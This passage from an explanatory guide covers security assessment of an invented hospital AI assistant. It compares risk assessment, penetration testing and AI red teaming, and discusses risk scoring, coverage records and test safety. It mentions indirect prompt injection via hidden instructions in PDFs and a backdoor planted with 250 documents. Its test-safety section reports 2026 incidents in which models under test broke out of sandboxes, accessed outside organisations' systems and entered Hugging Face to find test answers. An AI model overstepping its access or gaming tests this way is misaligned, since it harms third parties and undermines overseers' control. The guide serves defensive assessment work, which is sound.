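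After the minimum, the assessor spends more time on results that leave an important question open. Repeating the call that the messaging tool accepted without checking for approval would only confirm the fault, so the engineers should repair it while the testers find out whether the booking tool has the same one. Flaws often share a cause, such as a team that trusted the system prompt to enforce its rules, although the calculation allowed only one serious flaw per boundary. The leaked letters also justify more time, because the first sample left a wide range for the number of patients at risk.

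If the first tests find nothing, the assessor can return to the threat model and give the remaining days to the boundary where an undiscovered flaw would do the most harm. For the hospital, that is probably the application boundary, where a mistake can reach patients without a clinician seeing it first.

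## How it differs from a risk assessment

Deciding where an undiscovered flaw would do the most harm takes a risk assessment, which estimates the harm and its likelihood. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) treats risk as a function of the harm an event would cause and how likely the event is.

The guide defines a threat as an event or circumstance that could cause harm through an information system, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat could exploit. Impact is the size of the harm. Likelihood combines the chance that somebody starts an attack or an accident occurs with the chance that harm follows, both within a stated period. In the invented hospital example, a clerk looking up a neighbour is a threat, the missing permission filter is a vulnerability, and the exposure of the neighbour's psychiatric notes is the impact.

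A risk assessment estimates what matters, while a security assessment finds out what holds.

| | Risk assessment | Security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What could go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? | Do the system's protections work? |
| Inputs | Past incidents, threat reports, lists of assets, expert judgement, test results | The system itself, its settings and documents, and the people who run it |
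| Method | Estimating and ranking | Testing, inspection and interviews |
| Output | A ranked list of risks | Findings with evidence |
| Owner | The manager responsible for the system | The assessor, preferably someone independent of the builders |

A risk assessment also covers more kinds of events. NIST counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threats, so the hospital's list might include a flood in the server room. A risk assessment can also begin before there is a system to test.

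### How estimates and tests feed each other

In the US federal process that NIST describes, risk assessments help determine which security tests to run, how often and how rigorously. The tests reveal vulnerabilities, and the risk assessors then judge their severity. An official uses the updated assessment to decide whether the system may operate as it is or needs more controls. At the hospital, whoever has the authority to accept the remaining risk likewise decides whether to accept it.

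If the hospital tests only the risks with high scores, it may leave out a risk it wrongly believes is unlikely, and then nobody discovers the mistake. It is safer to choose tests by impact and by how little evidence supports the likelihood score.

NIST warns of a related bias, in which assessors can miss some risks depending on whether they start from threats, assets or vulnerabilities. Its guide suggests going through the system again from a different starting point. Test findings are a useful starting point for this because they are weaknesses that actually exist.

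### One entry in the hospital's register

A risk register is a list of risks with their scores and owners. One entry in the invented hospital's register reads, "The assistant shows a patient's record to someone without the right to see it."

The hospital scores likelihood over the first year of use on a scale where 1 means a chance below 1%, 2 means 1% to 10%, 3 means 10% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 90%, and 5 means more than 90%. Impact runs from 1 for a minor inconvenience to 5 for serious, lasting harm to patients. Before any testing, the managers give the entry a likelihood of 2 because they assume the assistant respects the record system's permissions. They give it an impact of 5 because the notes include psychiatric diagnoses and HIV results.

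In the retrieval test, 6 of 50 answers (12%) then include patients from other wards. The testers wrote the queries themselves, so real clerks may trigger the fault less often. But even at 1% per query, 500 queries would give a 99.3% chance of at least one leak, and a ward could easily make that many in a year. The likelihood rises to 5, and the impact stays at 5 because the clerk's account could also retrieve notes from the psychiatric ward.

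The engineers repair the index, and the retest finds no leak. This lowers the estimate, but not to zero. If p is the chance of a remaining fault before the retest and d is the chance that the retest would reveal it, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20% and d is 80%, the result is 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. It would be zero only if the retest were certain to reveal every fault. Records can also leak by routes the retest didn't cover, such as a stolen password or a visitor reading a clinician's screen. If those add a 3% chance, and a remaining fault would almost certainly cause a leak within the year, the total is about 8%, which is a likelihood rating of 2.

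| Stage | Likelihood | Impact | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2 | 5 | An assumption that the assistant respects the record system's permissions |
| After the retrieval test | 5 | 5 | Other wards' patients in 6 of 50 answers; psychiatric notes available by name |
| After the repair and retest | 2 | 5 | Permission filter in the database; no leak in the retest; other routes untested |

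The entry ends with the same scores it started with, although the hospital now knows far more. A manager who sees only the scores cannot tell the untested assumption from the repaired and tested filter, so the register needs the last column.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Many organisations multiply likelihood by impact, which would take this entry from 10 to 25 and back to 10. However, the scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distances between steps. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication is undefined on such scales. On the hospital's scale, a likelihood of 4 is between 5 and 90 times as high as a likelihood of 2, rather than twice as high.

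Multiplying can therefore put risks in the wrong order. Suppose another entry, "A reminder goes to the wrong phone", has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3. Its score is 12, so it ranks above the leaked records, which score 10. But if the leak has a 5% chance of exposing 1,000 patients and the reminder has a 70% chance of exposing ten, the expected number of patients exposed is 50 for the leak and 7 for the reminder. The ranking also depends on arbitrary labels. If the hospital labeled its top impact level 10 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but the leak would score 20 and rank first.

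Krisper describes the same problem in a US military standard that uses a risk matrix instead of multiplication. The matrix is a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of frequency and severity. In the example, one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the matrix rates the smaller leak medium and the weekly one high. Yet the smaller leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly one. Using a table instead of a product doesn't fix the problem when one category covers such different frequencies.

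Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges of real quantities, then simulate the combined losses. NIST prescribes no formula and leaves the choice to each organisation. It cautions that numerical methods lose much of their rigour when they hide subjective judgements, and that the experts' time may cost more than the precision is worth. This caution is relevant to a new hospital assistant because it has no record of past incidents to draw on.

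Matrices can still help people discuss risks and distinguish high risks from low ones, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu note in a public health study. The hospital can keep its five-point scales if it leaves the two scores separate and adds a percentage range wherever tests support one.

### Scoring methods for AI

Microsoft released a framework for assessing AI security risk in December 2021. *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) argues that relying too much on academic research into attacks on models oversimplifies the problem, so the framework covers everything from data collection to recovery after an incident. It adapts controls from ISO 27001:2013, an information-security standard, and describes the threat each one addresses.

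The online version, Microsoft's *AI risk assessment*, suggests a severity level based on how an organisation uses a model. The level is critical if the model takes in sensitive personal data or if a compromise could injure someone. Both apply to the hospital's assistant, so all its weaknesses would start as critical, and the hospital couldn't use the level to decide which to repair first.

Microsoft also provides a sample matrix of five types of attack, which rates poisoning as low in likelihood and high in impact. The low rating looks less justified since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, although likelihood also depends on whether anyone tries. The matrix omits prompt injection, so a hospital that copied it would have no row for instructions hidden in a clinic's PDF. Microsoft offers the matrix as a starting point and advises organisations to draw up their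 own with security architects, machine-learning engineers and red-team members. Microsoft (2026) has since expanded its Secure Development Lifecycle, its process for building secure software, to cover security concerns specific to AI.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to make scores reproducible by turning the scoring into rules that software can run. An assessor inspects specified files and scores each of 62 controls from 0 to 3. The rules combine these scores into a strength for each mitigation listed in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue:

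strength = the lower of (weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

A mitigation needs all of its mandatory controls but only one of its compensating controls. Suppose the hospital treats both login checks and a permission filter as mandatory for restricting access to notes. If the login checks score 3 and the filter scores 0, the mitigation's strength is 0. Each attack technique is then rated for feasibility under the rules, also from 0 to 3. If any core mitigation for a technique has a strength of 0, the technique's feasibility is 3, however good the other defences are. The system's owner sets the impact separately.

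Huang and colleagues used software to search for inputs that would break the rules, such as a case where improving a control made an attack more feasible. All 302 checks passed, which proves that the rules are consistent, but not that an attack rated 3 would succeed or that one rated 0 would fail.

The trial on real projects covered only five open-source projects and 15 of the 62 controls, because public files contain little evidence about the other controls. Controls without visible evidence scored 0, and every technique had an impact of 2. The team ran no attacks. When they set as many as eight controls per project to full strength, a summary index fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one technique at the highest feasibility. This shows that the scores respond to better controls, as intended. The index multiplies feasibility by impact and adds up the products, so it has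 the problem Krisper describes. Huang and colleagues call the index a heuristic and rely mainly on the number of techniques at each level.

Scoring also still depends on human judgement. Two assessors scored 15 controls on two of the projects and agreed exactly on 60% of the scores. Almost all the other scores differed by only one level, but the difference between 0 and 1 can decide whether a technique gets the highest feasibility rating. Many disagreements were about measures that the documentation described but that no file showed in operation. The hospital could use such rules to track changes between versions of its assistant, but it would still need the retrieval test to find out whether a permission filter that appears in the settings works.

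### Whether risk assessment should replace testing

Some practitioners think organisations ask for tests when they need a risk assessment. *Beyond the "AI Pentest"*, an unsigned online guide for security consultants, argues that ordinary software flaws have definite fixes, whereas a model's failures are probabilistic and often have none. Anyone who tries hard enough can trick a model, so showing this again gives the client nothing to act on. In the guide's example, a tester spends a week getting a customer-support bot to swear and reports a high-severity flaw. The client learns that retraining would cost $50,000 and accepts the risk, so the week's work makes nothing safer. The guide recommends asking whether a failure would matter, rather than whether a tester can cause one.

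The argument is strong for known model weaknesses, such as indirect prompt injection. The messaging tool has to reject messages that no clinician has approved, whether the hospital's assistant follows hidden instructions in 7% of runs or 3%. The hospital could have decided this before the testers wrote any PDFs, and another week of trying new wordings would not change it.

A risk assessment is much weaker at finding faults that nobody suspects. The guide keeps a testing phase but uses it to validate risks already identified in a workshop, where people can list only what occurs to them. At the hospital, nobody suspected that the supplier's notices went to a dead mailbox, so nobody would have listed it as a risk. A workshop would probably also have missed the attack that reconstructed encrypted answers from the lengths of their tokens. NIST lists undiscovered vulnerabilities as one reason risk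 estimates are uncertain. Even a listed risk can be tested too late, as might have happened with the leak of records, whose likelihood was originally rated 2.

The guide also claims, without giving figures, that most supposed AI vulnerabilities are really cloud vulnerabilities, such as accounts with excessive permissions or services open to the internet. If that is true, it is a reason to test more, because these are ordinary flaws with clear fixes.

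A test may be needed to judge whether a failure matters. Before the search for memorised letters, the hospital's managers might have guessed that the model would repeat a handful of them. The estimate from the sample was roughly 1,200 to 2,900, which is a good reason to withdraw the model rather than accept the risk. The hospital can use its register to keep testers from repeatedly proving known model weaknesses, and spend the time saved on open-ended testing of the index, the tools and the arrangements with its supplier.

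## How it differs from an infrastructure penetration test

The hospital in the invented example may already pay for an infrastructure penetration test, which is open-ended testing of its computers. A manager could reasonably ask why the assistant needs anything more.

### How a penetration test works

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined target to show which weaknesses an attacker could exploit. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

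During planning, the testers and the organisation's managers agree on the goals, rules and targets. For an external test, the targets are usually a list of internet addresses, and the testers check that every address belongs to the organisation. During discovery, the testers first use scanning software to find the machines that respond, the services they run and often the version numbers. They then look up those versions in public databases of known vulnerabilities.

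A scanner can identify only possible weaknesses, and it raises many false alarms, so in the attack phase the testers try to exploit each weakness. If they gain more access, they return to the discovery phase to see what they can now reach. They keep records throughout, and in the final report they rate the risk of each vulnerability and suggest a remedy. Retesting can confirm that a repair worked.

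Suppose the hospital agrees to a test of 60 addresses on its internal network. A scan shows that the server holding the assistant's search index runs an outdated remote-management program, and a public database lists a serious flaw in that version. The testers use the flaw to take control of the server, where they find a password that opens the booking database. The engineers update the program and change the password, and the testers confirm that neither the flaw nor the old password still works.

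### Where the two methods differ

Unlike the penetration test, which worked from a list of machines, a boundary-based assessment follows data flows. It therefore includes the clinic's PDF, which could put a false dose in a letter even if every listed machine were fully up to date. The list also leaves out the supplier's servers, because the hospital cannot authorise an attack on another company's machines.

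Results from a penetration test are usually easier to repeat than those from an AI security assessment. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe traditional vulnerabilities as generally reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rate. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. Some ordinary software flaws may also take several attempts to exploit, because the attacker must act during the brief moment when a program has extra privileges. Some flaws in AI systems are easy to repeat. The hospital's messaging tool, for example, accepted unapproved messages every time the testers called it directly.

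A software update can often remove a conventional flaw completely, but many well-known weaknesses in AI models have no such fix, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. For example, researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can make a model misidentify it, but have made little progress in preventing this. Conventional security also has a few lasting problems, such as Spectre, a family of processor flaws. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, for instance, while indirect prompt injection remained possible. Similarly, the hospital can close the finding about its messaging tool once the tool checks approvals, but it has to keep the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions on its list of residual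 risks.

Harm can also occur when every component works as designed, as when the hospital's index showed a clerk the notes of patients on other wards. A vulnerability scanner would have found no defective software. Penetration testers do look for harmful combinations, but usually combinations of vulnerabilities rather than of components that each work as designed.

Conversely, Sinha and colleagues note that suitable controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. For example, the repaired messaging tool blocks messages from a model that someone has tricked.

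The clerk in the index test asked an ordinary question and did not want to see those notes. Microsoft's red team imitates such users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

Penetration testers sometimes examine people and procedures. They may pose as help desk staff to get a password, or run a test that only senior managers know about to see how IT staff respond. But Scarfone and colleagues warn that limited time often narrows the scope of testing, and that testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to reveal weaknesses in policy. A tester could trick an engineer into giving up a password without ever reading the clause that lets the hospital's supplier replace the model.

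### Microsoft's video-processing case

Conventional flaws can still expose an AI system, as Microsoft's red team found when it tested a generative AI service that processed videos. An outdated version of FFmpeg, an open-source video and audio program, made the service vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to fetch something on their behalf. Because the server is inside the network, it may reach internal resources that the outsider cannot.

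The testers first scanned the services the application used. They then prepared a malicious video file, submitted it to the service and checked the response for details of internal resources. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, an attacker could potentially have used the flaw to reach those resources and gain more privileges within the system.

The service's engineers updated FFmpeg to a secure version and moved it into an isolated environment without access to network resources. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage if someone finds another.

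No test of the model would have found this flaw, because it was in the software that opened the file. The attack didn't depend on how the model interpreted the video or whether it refused harmful requests.

The hospital's program for extracting text from clinics' PDFs is similar, because it also opens files from outsiders. A network scan could miss this program if it runs inside the application and doesn't answer network requests itself, so the testers need a list of software components and their versions as well as a list of addresses. The engineers should isolate the program even if it is up to date, since it doesn't need to contact other machines while it reads a PDF.

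### Fitting infrastructure into the assessment

The hospital doesn't necessarily need a new penetration test for every AI system. Scarfone and colleagues say a yearly test may be enough, with simpler scans in between, because penetration tests are expensive and can disrupt live systems. The assessor can use the latest results if the test covered the assistant's servers and nobody has made major changes since. If the hospital installed the index server after the last test, it should have that server tested before release, preferably using a copy.

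The assessor also needs to work out how an infrastructure flaw affects the assistant. A penetration tester might describe the outdated server as one compromised internal machine. Because the server holds the search index, the assessor should record the flaw at the data boundary and may rate it more severe than the penetration tester did.

### AI red teaming and its two levels

AI red teaming, the adversarial testing of an AI model or system, falls between an infrastructure penetration test and a boundary-based assessment. Testers usually try to bring about a stated harmful outcome. Like penetration testers, AI red teams imitate attackers, but they spend much of their time sending inputs to a model and judging the answers.

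Majumdar and colleagues distinguish micro-level red teaming, which examines the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the micro level, testers look for the limits of the model's abilities, unusual inputs that reveal unexpected behaviour, and risks that might otherwise appear only in use.

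At inception, a red team might ask whether the hospital needs a language model, since a template filled in from the record system could be enough for simple discharges. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the index, the fine-tuned model and the backups once the hospital stops using the assistant. Findings at each level should inform the other. For example, if testers find memorised letters in the model, a macro-level team can reconsider whether to fine-tune on real letters.

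Majumdar and colleagues object to concentrating on the micro level and to waiting until a system exists, because red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone committed to it. The second criticism also applies to a pre-deployment assessment, since the supplier has received 20,000 letters by the time the hospital's assessors arrive. A boundary-based assessment covers more than micro-level red teaming but less than the macro level, because it deals with security shortly before release and leaves others to decide whether the assistant is worth having.

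Published research shows a similar division. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about conventional red teaming and 99 about AI red teaming. None of the conventional papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported pre-engagement planning, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of ordinary software. Some teams may do more than they report in papers.

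Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Supporters of a separate discipline reply that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that the wrong structure could hold the field back while it is changing quickly. Under either view, the hospital needs both AI and cyber red-teaming skills to test the full path of an attack delivered through a clinic's PDF.

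### What the critics say

The best-known criticism of AI red teaming is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), in which Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six public exercises and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or how to report it. They claim that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer. But they still consider it useful, and accept that companies may apply it effectively in private.

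The six exercises support both parts of that judgement. All of them revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The companies often gave few details of their remedies, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had dealt with the problems. Time limits also affected the results. Hired members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The hospital's testers could make the same mistake if their contract rewarded them for the number of successful attacks.

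Even the wording of the attacker's instructions can change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions. The same attacking model used each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five target models, or 22,500 in total. Instructions that described the risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples were also associated with more successes, while those that defined harm were associated with fewer.

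The effects of examples and definitions are hard to separate because they came from only five original texts. Human testers might also respond differently from a model. Still, the hospital should ask for the testers' instructions along with the results. If one team looks for "privacy problems" and another for "a diagnosis from a past letter", a difference in their success rates may be weak evidence about the models they tested.

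At a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), participants from universities, government and industry acknowledged that AI red teaming had no best practices. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) adds that most exercises examine a model in isolation. The results of these exercises describe what happened under specific conditions at one time, although people often treat them as an assurance of safety.

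Testers who use standard tools still need to define the threat. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, which evaluated 23 red-teaming resources and related tools, warns that a tool built for one threat can mislead testers about another. For instance, a tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing confidential data doesn't fully represent the risk that the same assistant will damage computer systems on its own. At the hospital, software that searches for memorised letters wouldn't test ward permissions.

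Red-teaming reports are still inconsistent. Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a presentation at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. They agreed that a report should include the threat model, details of the method, the harms the testers produced, and information that helps someone fix the problem. The hospital can write these items into its contract with a red team. It can also include questions from Feffer and colleagues, such as whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's and who is responsible for the remedy.

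### When a penetration test includes AI

A penetration tester might argue that a modern test with AI in scope already does all this, and would be partly right. Scarfone and colleagues define penetration testing broadly enough to include applications, so the hospital could add the model, the index and the tools to the list of targets.

Some providers sell tests of this kind. LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* describes an "AI application penetration test" that starts from the system's architecture, identifies its trust boundaries and tests how someone could abuse them. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) recommends that testers examine the training data and possible leaks if the organisation has fine-tuned a model. A test that included both would cover much of the hospital's model, data and application boundaries,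 but it might leave out governance, such as the supplier's right to replace the model and the hospital's procedure for approving a new version.

Providers use the terms "penetration test" and "AI red teaming" differently, so the name alone doesn't show what kind of test a service is. Schellman says that a penetration test that includes AI can also be called AI red teaming. LevelBlue sells an AI red team assessment separately from its penetration test and says the two are not interchangeable. The red team assessment starts from an attacker's objective and also shows whether the organisation's staff detect the attack. Both companies are describing what they sell, so their pages are evidence of how they use the terms but not of how well the tests work.

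The hospital should therefore compare what each offer covers and what evidence it would provide. One company might propose an "AI red team" that sends 2,000 prompts to the hosted model. Another might propose a "penetration test" that uses an account for each hospital role, submits PDFs as an outside clinic, calls the tools directly and tries to release an unapproved model. The second offer is much closer to a boundary-based assessment. Before signing, the hospital should also ask how often the testers will repeat each attack, what evidence they will accept for the supplier's part of the system, and whether the price includes a retest.

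The table compares four activities as organisations often scope them. Here, model red teaming means testing the fine-tuned model without the hospital's index or tools. The verdicts are judgements about the invented example.

| Flaw | Risk assessment | Infrastructure penetration test | Model red teaming | Boundary-based assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats past letters | Unlikely: managers may list the risk, but nobody checks the model | No: nobody sends prompts to the model | Probably, if testers look for leaks and can compare outputs with the letters | Yes: testers compare outputs with tuning letters and set-aside letters |
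| The index ignores ward permissions | Unlikely: managers assume that the permissions still apply | Unlikely: the search software has no known defect to exploit | No: the index is outside the test | Yes: testers run the same queries from different accounts |
| The messaging tool sends unapproved messages | Unlikely: managers recognise the harm but assume the approval step works | Possibly, if testers obtain the assistant's credentials and try the tool | Unlikely: the model may propose a message, but the tool is outside the test | Yes: testers call the tool without an approval |
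| The supplier can replace the model unnoticed | Possibly, if someone reads the contract and questions the procedure | No: the contract and the release procedure are outside the agreed targets | No: testers examine one version | Yes: assessors read the contract, try an unapproved version and request a practice notice |
| The index server runs outdated software | Unlikely: managers may list outdated software without identifying this server | Yes: a scan shows the version, and an attack confirms the flaw | No: the server is outside the test | Only if the assessor includes a penetration test or uses a recent one that covers this server |

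## Running the assessment and deciding on release

In the invented example, the hospital gives its assessors 26 working days. Two testers work throughout, and others join when their knowledge is needed. Majumdar and colleagues recommend mixed teams because technical staff are best placed to investigate a model's weaknesses, policy experts notice conflicts with regulations, and specialists in the field can judge the practical effects of a failure.

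| Stage | Inputs | People besides the testers | Output | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, days 1–4 | Inventory, contracts, settings, earlier test reports | An engineer who built the system, a clinician, a records manager, a contact at the supplier | Data-flow diagram, assessment plan, written permissions | Every flow has an owner and a planned check; the test copy has passed its isolation check |
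| Boundary tests, days 5–20 | The plan, a test copy, fictitious patients, an account for each role | A pharmacist, the managers of the index and the tools, the on-call manager | Findings with evidence, coverage record | Every planned check has a result or a reason why it has none |
| Follow-up, days 21–24 | All findings in one list | The engineers responsible for the affected parts | Results for complete attack routes; the extent of the worst finding | The testers have tried at least one complete route |
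| Reporting, days 25–26 | Findings and coverage record | The owner of each finding | Assessment report | Every finding has a severity and an owner who has agreed to deal with it |

The 26 days don't include repairs or retests, so the hospital should book the testers for a few extra days from the start. On the first day, the assessors also send the supplier their questions and requests for permission, because the answers may take weeks.

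During mapping, the hospital's managers write down what would stop the release. Majumdar and colleagues advise the people planning an AI system to state what it must never do. The hospital's list might include "a patient's notes reach someone outside the care team" and "a patient receives a message that no clinician approved". If the managers wait until they see the results, and three wards are expecting the assistant on Monday, they may be tempted to lower the standard.

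### Keeping to the minimum

Each boundary gets four days, whatever the testers find at the others. Suppose they test the model first and discover on the third day that it repeats past letters. They report the finding to the owner at once, finish the planned checks and move to the next boundary on schedule, even though they could easily spend two more weeks finding out which letters leak and why. If they want more time for the letters, they have to ask for some of the four follow-up days, which the lead assessor allocates only after seeing the results from all four boundaries.

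Testers spend the full four days on each boundary, even if they finish the planned checks early. Direct calls to the messaging tool might take only a morning, which leaves time to try things that nobody thought to plan. The lead assessor should interrupt the schedule only for an emergency, such as signs that a real intruder is already in the system.

Reserving days for follow-up sacrifices little breadth. Take the invented numbers used earlier to compare ways of dividing 20 days, where each boundary has a 50% chance of a serious flaw. Spending four days at each boundary and four more at one of them leaves a 58% chance that a flaw remains, compared with 56% for five days at each. If one boundary has a 90% chance of a flaw and the others 5% each, the plan with follow-up days leaves a 24% chance when the extra days go to the high-risk boundary and 44% when they go to another, compared with 37%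 for the equal split. By day 21, the lead assessor has some evidence for choosing where to spend the extra days.

In the example, the testers spend two of the follow-up days testing the complete route from a clinic's PDF to an unapproved message. They spend the other two on the booking tool and find that it also accepts unapproved bookings.

### Assessment plan, report and plan of action

US federal agencies follow a seven-step process from NIST: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. SAFE-AI, the framework by Kressel and colleagues, adds AI-specific guidance to the prepare, select and assess steps. The assess step produces three documents.

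The security assessment plan sets out the scope, how the assessors will carry out the assessment, the information they need and the rules for working together. Most of SAFE-AI's additions, including its interview questions, affect this plan. The hospital's plan is ready on day 4. It might, for example, schedule the testers to call every function of the messaging tool in the test copy, using the assistant's credentials, on days 13 and 14.

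The security assessment report contains the findings and recommendations. SAFE-AI doesn't change the requirements for this report, so it covers both the leaking model and an outdated server. The hospital's managers receive the report on day 26, but they already know about the serious findings because the testers reported each one on the day they confirmed it.

The plan of action and milestones comes after the engineers have made their first repairs and the assessors have retested them, so it lists only the remaining work. One entry could read: "The supplier's contract requires no notice of new model versions. Owner: chief information officer. New contract due in 12 weeks. Retest: a practice notice reaches the person who runs the tests." *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also calls for test results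 from before and after each repair and a procedure for escalating late repairs.

Majumdar and colleagues add that someone should check whether a repair has caused a new problem. The hospital's new permission filter might stop the clerk from reading psychiatric notes, for example, but also hide a patient's notes from the doctor covering the ward at night. The retest therefore also needs to check that people who should have access still have it.

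### Keeping the tests from causing harm

In 2026, several laboratories disclosed that AI models had reached real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional network, and they had been told they had no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment had left the connection open.

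In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until July. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything.

OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but OpenAI (2026) reported that models under test had exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen instances of forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI wasn't running its software for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. It later estimated that the current version of that software would have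 alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The hospital's tests are much less dangerous because nobody is asking a model to break into a network. The laboratories had also reduced their models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and software its customers' models run with, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in some cases fell by a factor of more than 100. But the hospital's assistant can send messages, and the testers may use AI agents to generate attacks, so the testers still need some of the same precautions.

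The first is an isolated network. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three US agencies recommend limiting AI agents under test to a strict list of network addresses and routing the necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The hospital can't close every connection, because the model runs on the supplier's servers. Before the first test and after any change to the network, someone should try to reach a forbidden address from each test machine. In Anthropic's case, checking only the documentation would have missed the open connection, because both companies believed it was closed.

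Deliberately giving a model internet access can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a model took unauthorised actions in a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had intentionally given it internet access. The institute paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most testing after tightening its internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering the design of the tests.

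The records in the test copy must be synthetic, including the contact details. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. A fictitious patient with a randomly chosen phone number could cause a similar problem, because the number might belong to a real person. Testers should use only phone numbers and email addresses they control.

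One named person must be able to stop the tests at any hour without asking permission, and a deputy must be available when that person is not. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The hospital can be stricter and pause before checking the alert, since stopping a test copy delays only the testers.

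If the testers use AI agents, someone has to watch them. The US agencies recommend a shutdown policy for cases where the monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. The testers should also tell each agent which systems it may attack. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of this kind would probably have kept its models off the internet. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials, which still restrict an agent that ignores its instructions.

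The assessors need written permission from every supplier whose systems the tests could affect, including the companies behind the model, the booking system and the messaging service. To send a test PDF from a real clinic's account, they need the clinic's permission too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary, lists the usual terms of a penetration test, such as the targets, the excluded systems, the conditions for stopping and the duty to report any contact with real data. The hospital's permissions should also state the test dates and the maximum load, because other customers may share the supplier's servers.

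### Recording coverage

The coverage record lists every planned check, including those that the testers didn't finish. "Tested" means that they completed the planned checks on the version the hospital intends to release. It doesn't mean that the part is secure, and the messaging tool is an example of a part that they tested and found faulty. These are some entries from the invented record:

| Item | Status | What the testers did | What remains, and why |
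|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging tool's permissions | Tested | Made all the planned calls directly, without the model | Only the retest |
| Memorised letters | Partly tested | Tried three kinds of prompt on 200 of the 20,000 letters | Exact probabilities, because the supplier does not release the weights |
| Backdoor triggers | Partly tested | Tried the names of wards, clinics and drugs | Other phrases, because there are too many to try |
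| Resistance to floods of requests | Partly tested | Raised the load to the supplier's limit | Heavier loads, because the supplier refused permission |
| Supplier's deletion of prompts | Not tested | Read the contract and the supplier's answers | Inspection of the storage, because the hospital has no access |
| Patients' replies in other languages | Not tested | Nothing | All checks, because the testers ran out of time |

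Managers can use the reasons to decide what to do next. They can pay for two more days to test replies in other languages. They could ask the supplier for an auditor's report on the deletion of prompts. Testers can't try every possible trigger on any budget, so someone has to accept the remaining risk or do without the model.

A single figure such as "85% covered" would hide these differences. It would also depend on how finely the assessors had divided the list, since ten easy checks on the booking screen would outweigh a single search for memorised letters.

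Each entry also needs the date, the model version, the system prompt and the settings of the test environment. The SC Media commentary gives the hypothetical example of a testing company that discovers, three months later, that it configured an environment incorrectly. Without a record of the settings, the company couldn't tell which customers' results were affected. If the hospital's testers discover that the test copy used an old permission file for two days, they can use the record to find which tests to repeat.

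### One scale for different findings

The hospital's report includes a leak rate, a tool that accepts unapproved calls and a notice that went to a dead mailbox. To compare them, the assessors rate the impact on one patient, the number of patients a fault could reach before somebody stopped it, and how easily an attacker could begin. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines tell organisations to set their own measures of risk. The hospital uses these:

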